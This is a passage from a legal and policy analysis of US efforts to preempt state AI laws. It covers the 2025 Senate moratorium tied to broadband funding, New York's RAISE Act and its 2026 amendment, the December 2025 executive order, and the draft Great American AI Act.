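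But the amendment seems to have fixed the re-award problem. If Commerce withdrew a state's old grant for poor performance and awarded the money again, that money would not come from the new $500 million, so neither (p) nor (q) would apply to it. Consistent with this, Bullock wrote in a December 2025 summary that the final drafts would have endangered BEAD funding only for states that chose to accept some of the new money.

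Whether the amendment met the parliamentarian's requirement depends on what "conditions" meant. If she was concerned only with which states had to obey the ban, the amendment met the requirement, because a state that took no new money could ignore the ban. If she also wanted the penalty confined to the new money, the amendment fell short. Axios understood her decision to require text that plainly separated the $42 billion from the ban, which the amendment did not include. It is hard to say which she meant, because the public had only the Democrats' short account of her advice.

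By this stage Cruz's office no longer denied that states could lose old money. It maintained that a state could have BEAD funding rescinded only if it took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). LawAI said almost exactly the same thing about the breach scenario. Cruz could still call the arrangement voluntary, but a state that accepted the new grant would also have put its old one at risk.

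By then Cantwell had a new objection, that Lutnick could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. The amendment did not explicitly give Commerce that power, and Cruz's office replied that Cantwell was "still wrong". But states needed federal approval to spend most of their grants, with final plans due on 4 September, and they had little prospect of overturning a refusal in court. Commerce could therefore have put real pressure on states to accept the money even if they had no legal duty to do so.

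### Whether companies could enforce the ban

Bullock and Arnold thought that an AI company could probably sue to stop a state from applying a prohibited law, whatever Commerce did, so a state that broke the ban might have faced more than the loss of grants. Some commentators had assumed that Commerce alone would decide how strictly to enforce the ban.

They relied first on the wording of (q), which said that no state the ban covered "may enforce" a law regulating AI. This was a direct prohibition that required no action by Commerce, and neither the draft nor the existing BEAD statute made withdrawing grants the only remedy. The Airline Deregulation Act contains a similar prohibition, which airlines used successfully against Texas in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The state's attorney general had threatened to sue several airlines under state consumer protection law over their fare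 advertisements. The airlines sued first, and the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped Texas from acting against the advertisements.

Arnold and Bullock's memo describes how an AI company could do something similar. If it expected a state to sue, it could ask a federal court to declare that the ban blocked the state's law. If the state had already sued, the company could raise the ban as a defence and ask the court to dismiss the case. The memo adds that an out-of-state company would get such a case moved to federal court. This is doubtful, because a state does not count as a citizen under the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, and a federal defence is not normally enough to move a case. The company could still have used the defence in state court, because state judges must apply federal law too.

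*Morales* is also weaker support than it looks, because the Airline Deregulation Act bound every state directly, while the Senate moratorium was a condition on a grant. The Supreme Court has been much less willing to let private parties enforce grant conditions. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, decided on 26 June 2025, the day Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo, Planned Parenthood and a patient had sued South Carolina for excluding the organisation from Medicaid. The Court held that the Medicaid provision they relied on gave them no right to sue under Section 1983, the main federal statute for suing state officials who violate federal rights. When a state breaks a grant condition, the federal government's usual remedy is to cut off the money.

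A company trying to block a preempted law does not need Section 1983, because it can ask a court to use its general power to stop officials from enforcing an invalid law. *Medina* therefore would not have settled the matter. *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) is more relevant. Medicaid providers in Idaho asked a federal court to use that power to make the state pay them more. The Supreme Court refused, because Congress had provided another remedy (withholding federal funds) and because the payment standard was too vague for judges to apply. The Court added that the funding remedy alone might not have ruled out a lawsuit.

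The moratorium also came with a funding remedy. But a ban on enforcing certain laws is easier for a judge to apply than a standard for fair Medicaid payments, so a company would have had a reasonable chance of distinguishing *Armstrong*. The Blackburn amendment would have reduced that chance, because its test of "undue or disproportionate burden" is vague enough that a court might have left the matter to Commerce.

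A company that waited for the state to sue would have been in a stronger position. *Armstrong* itself recognised that once a case is properly in court, judges cannot apply a state law that federal law forbids. The Supreme Court has also let Medicaid's grant conditions override state law. In *Wos v. E.M.A.* (2013), it held that one such condition overrode a North Carolina law that let the state claim up to a third of an injured patient's damages.

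Bullock and Arnold's "probably" therefore seems right for the defence but somewhat too confident for the lawsuit. They cited only *Morales* and did not discuss the cases on grant conditions. Others repeated their conclusion without the "probably". For example, the Center for American Progress treated private enforcement as a fact in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (November 2025), and cited their commentary in support.

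### The Byrd Rule arguments

Weil had argued in May that the House ban clearly broke the Byrd Rule. State AI laws might affect the federal budget a little, for example by changing what agencies pay for AI products, but that effect was remote and incidental to the ban's real purpose. The ban also wasn't a necessary term or condition of the bill's $500 million for Commerce's own technology, because Commerce could buy new computers whether or not California regulated AI.

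Weil compared the ban with two provisions that the parliamentarian had rejected in 2021. One would have raised the federal minimum wage. The CBO expected large budgetary effects, because the increase would have changed some federal workers' pay, spending on Medicaid and food assistance, and tax revenue. The parliamentarian still found these effects merely incidental to a broad change in labour policy. The other provision would have given legal status or work permits to some undocumented immigrants. She reportedly called it a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its effect on the budget. Democrats, who controlled the Senate, accepted both rulings. A ban on state AI laws was also a major policy change, and its connection to the budget was much weaker.

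This is a strong argument, but no public ruling on the House text confirmed it. Senate Republicans switched to a funding condition instead. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described the switch as a response to the House version's likely failure under the rule.

Some critics expected the new design to fail too. Bobby Kogan, who directs federal budget policy at the Center for American Progress, predicted that even an optional moratorium tied to BEAD would probably be ruled out, because the condition would be merely incidental to the funding. But the parliamentarian cleared it, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). Unlike the House version, the new design would bind only the states that received the money, so their agreement to the ban could count as a term of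 the grant.

Arnold and Bullock did not contest that ruling. They agreed that a promise not to enforce AI laws was a valid condition of a grant, but they thought the drafts went further than that by affecting the old BEAD money and by letting private companies enforce the ban. Congress had provided the old money in 2021, so a condition on it was not a condition on any spending in the 2025 bill. On 27 June, the parliamentarian largely agreed with them on this point.

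On private enforcement, they argued that a lawsuit by an AI company could not be a term of a grant between Commerce and a state, because the company is not a party to the grant. The company might sue years after the state took the money, and a victory would block a state law without changing federal spending.

Arnold and Bullock's objection still has force even though private parties already enforce some grant conditions. Students, for example, can sue universities under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. But Congress did not have to get Title IX past the Byrd Rule, which requires a condition to be necessary, and BEAD could distribute $500 million without giving AI companies a right to sue. The objection would matter less if courts followed *Armstrong* and dismissed such lawsuits, although companies could still have used the ban as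 a defence.

The parliamentarian's announced decisions dealt with the money but did not mention private enforcement. Arnold and Bullock had suggested an easy fix, to state that Commerce could enforce the ban only by denying or withdrawing the new BEAD funding. That would also have protected the old grants. The 29 June amendment contained no such limit.

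## New York's RAISE Act and other state laws on frontier AI

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 12 June 2025, while the US Senate was still rewriting the moratorium, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The act regulates companies that build frontier models. The version now due to take effect is much milder than the one the legislature passed.

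### What the Act requires

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model mainly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, and only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

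Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to two state agencies. It also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The strictest rule barred a developer from releasing a model if the release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This version did not require the outside audits that Frazier and Thierer had criticised in May.

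Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul had first negotiated changes with the legislature, and the signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), made that agreement the basis for signing. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced nearly the whole text:

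| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
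| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the amended text, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but a vague framework contains few commitments that a developer could violate.

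The amendment also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the June version, developers had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Now they must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. If hackers stole a developer's most dangerous model and no one was hurt, this part of the Act would not require the developer to tell New York. Neither version lets private individuals sue.

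According to Center Forward (2026), California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA), or SB 315, has similar transparency rules and adds audits by outside firms.

IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks. So far, frontier safety law has varied less between states than Frazier and Thierer feared, although Illinois's audits show that states can still take different approaches.

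### How the moratorium would have affected RAISE

Bullock and Arnold's June 2025 commentaries covered the moratorium's general design and did not analyze the RAISE Act. Haykel named the act that month as a law that both the House and Senate texts would curb, and the wording of both texts supports this.

The moratorium would have covered laws regulating AI models in interstate commerce. It defined a model as a software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs. New York's bill used almost the same definition. A developer might sell the same model in every state, so the interstate commerce requirement would rarely have mattered.

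RAISE is also very unlikely to count as a generally applicable law. This is a safe inference from Bullock's later view of SB 53, since RAISE, like SB 53, places duties only on AI developers.

None of the other exceptions would have protected RAISE. The act is not meant to speed up AI adoption, and its safety protocol is the kind of documentation requirement the moratorium targeted. The House text exempted provisions with criminal penalties, but RAISE has only civil ones. Under the Blackburn amendment, New York might have argued that the rule against false statements about safety was a law on deceptive practices. But that rule, too, applies only to frontier developers, so it would probably have failed the amendment's burden test if the test covered the whole list. New York could still have used its ordinary consumer protection law against a company that lied.

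Under the House text, New York could have kept RAISE but could not have enforced it until 2035. Under the last Senate draft, it could have enforced RAISE by turning down a few million dollars of new broadband money, and it had good reason to do so. The Senate version would therefore probably not have stopped the frontier law that the moratorium's supporters complained about most often, while discouraging poorer states from copying that law.

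### The December 2025 executive order

The Republican attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025 failed too. Bullock noted in December that Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals the White House had supported.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Bullock explained that a president generally cannot override state laws alone, although some headlines suggested that the order had done so. Congress can preempt state law, and so can an agency if Congress has given it the power. An executive order can only tell federal officials how to use powers they already have. This order told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws and withhold money from the states that had them, and the Federal Communications Commission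 (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard.

A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the signed version did neither. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the government would target SB 53 and similar laws such as RAISE.

#### The dormant commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. The order suggested that the Justice Department use it to challenge state AI laws.

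According to Bullock, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws place excessive burdens on companies across the country while doing little for the state's own residents. The firm cited RAISE as an example of a proposal whose large promised safety benefits were unlikely to materialize.

The firm's argument depends on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, and the Supreme Court struck down the order. The Court held that even a state law that treats everyone equally can be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock pointed out that Arizona was only trying to improve the reputation of its growers, and that the Court expressly distinguished safety laws, which states have traditionally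 written.

Bullock relied more on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Most of the farmers affected were in other states. Bullock read the case mainly as showing that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders, which RAISE does not do. Whether RAISE's safety benefits justify its costs is a policy question, and Bullock thought it unlikely that a federal court would overrule New York's legislature on it.

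This makes *Ross* sound more decisive than it was. Only three justices supported the passage Bullock quotes, in which Justice Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". The other six still thought courts could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*, so Andreessen Horowitz's argument was not hopeless in principle.

The firm's argument is much weaker against RAISE as amended. The firm was writing about a version of the bill that banned risky releases and set fines of up to $30 million. The current Act mostly requires documents that developers already have to publish in California, and Bullock says every frontier developer was writing such safety protocols anyway. A judge who did weigh the burden would probably find it small.

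#### Broadband money again

Bullock considered the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to influence state legislatures. The order directed Commerce to withhold "non-deployment" BEAD funds, which states planned to spend on something other than building networks. By one estimate, these funds come to more than $21 billion, about half of the program.

The Senate moratorium would have let a state avoid the condition by declining new money. The executive order offered no such choice, and any state with a law on Commerce's list could lose funds that Congress had already set aside for it. Because no new statute backed the order, states' best legal argument is that Congress fixed how BEAD money should be divided and did not authorise Commerce to withhold it over an unrelated policy. The order's stated connection between the two was that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction.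 Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because requiring AI companies to publish safety documents doesn't make it harder to lay cable.

States had recently won a similar case against the Department of Transportation, which had tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on grant conditions.

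A BEAD case would be harder for the states, because the BEAD statute shields Commerce's decisions from most legal challenges. States might get around this by arguing that Commerce had acted outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but Bullock calls the exception narrow and concludes that the outcome is uncertain. Even a state that expected to win might drop an AI bill to avoid waiting years for its money.

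The order also directed every agency to look for other discretionary grants it could withhold. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Bullock expected most of these grants to be safe, but whether an agency can withhold them depends on how much freedom Congress gave it.

#### A federal disclosure standard

The FCC proposal was aimed most directly at laws like RAISE, because a federal reporting standard could replace state transparency rules. Bullock's scepticism is well founded, because the FCC can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made judges less willing to let agencies find broad new powers in old statutes. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter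 of preemption, concluded that using the Communications Act this way would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The amended RAISE Act lets New York's regulator treat compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule as compliance with the state's, provided the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Developers must still send New York a copy of each report.

#### What happened next

Colorado's AI law, the only state law that Trump's order named, led to a court fight, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. By July 2026 Colorado had replaced that law with a less demanding one. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim is slightly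 too broad, since an agency can preempt state law where Congress allows it, but it holds for most of what the order proposed.

The administration's view of AI risk also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House then ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argued in July that the government was improvising with powers that were not designed for AI, and that Congress urgently needed to write proper rules.

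### The Great American AI Act

The most developed proposal for such rules was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 (GAAIA). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would combine federal safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on certain state laws.

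Bullock called GAAIA's safety rules the best yet proposed at the federal level. They closely resemble those in California, New York and Illinois, and some passages copy SB 53 almost word for word. But GAAIA would also let the Department of Commerce write detailed regulations and set minimum standards. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very short, general safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's regulator can make some rules under RAISE, but Bullock doubted that a state financial agency could supervise California software companies as closely as Commerce could.

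Audits are another example. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and AISMA gives the state no explicit power to set rules for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Under GAAIA, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock also found two weaknesses in the draft. It doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate, and it protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law. Trahan's office said it might be willing to fix both.

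Bullock still judged the draft "net-negative" because of its preemption clause. The clause would block any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause would exempt generally applicable laws, as well as rules on "post-deployment activities".

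RAISE would almost certainly lose most of its force, because its framework and risk assessments concern decisions made before release. New York might be able to keep parts of the duty to report incidents involving models already in use.

Bullock could have accepted that in exchange for stronger federal rules. The dispute is over what else the clause would block. Some commentators think it covers only the three state frontier laws and future laws like them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* also described the ban as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models". Bullock wrote that if that reading were right, GAAIA would be "a very reasonable compromise" and most of the AI safety community would stop opposing it.

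Bullock thought a court would probably consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred California from adding its own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. Similarly, a state rule on how companion chatbots treat children might formally apply to the company running the chatbot, but GAAIA might still preempt it if the company could comply only by retraining the model.

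Bullock acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the slaughterhouse statute had a broader preemption clause. Supporters of the narrow reading can fairly argue that the word "specifically" should have some effect. But even a test based only on wording would cover more than frontier safety laws. A Texas law expressly forbids *developing* an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, so the claim that GAAIA affects only three laws is hard to defend. Bullock suggested that if Obernolte and Trahan intended a one-for-one exchange, they should amend the clause to say so.

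Bullock was even more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. As AI becomes more capable, states may want stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when GAAIA would stop them. Bullock feared that the federal rules of 2026 could stay in place indefinitely. That fear is less convincing, because the preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, though three years is still a long time in AI.

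Supporters of preemption see the loss of state laws as a benefit. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about a separate proposal from Senator Cantwell, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law can help consumers and companies only if it replaces the state rules. Londono called a patchwork of state laws costly and confusing. Critics on the other side thought GAAIA's safety rules were too weak. Bullock replied that Congress had seen no stronger comprehensive proposal, and urged these critics to improve the draft or offer a serious alternative.

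### The position in December 2026

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services has created an office to run it and opened registration for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

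Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This somewhat supports Bullock's doubts about state capacity. Hochul also said New York could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably take a new law, because RAISE mainly lets the office add requirements on reporting and publication.

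Some free-market analysts now accept part of what these laws do. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. But people still disagree about who should write the rules. On 2 December a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated preemption at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

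Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Cantwell, who led the opposition to the moratorium's broadband terms, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Many members of the new Congress want stricter AI regulation, but Trump can veto it, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law Trump opposes. Republicans will need Democratic votes to preempt RAISE.
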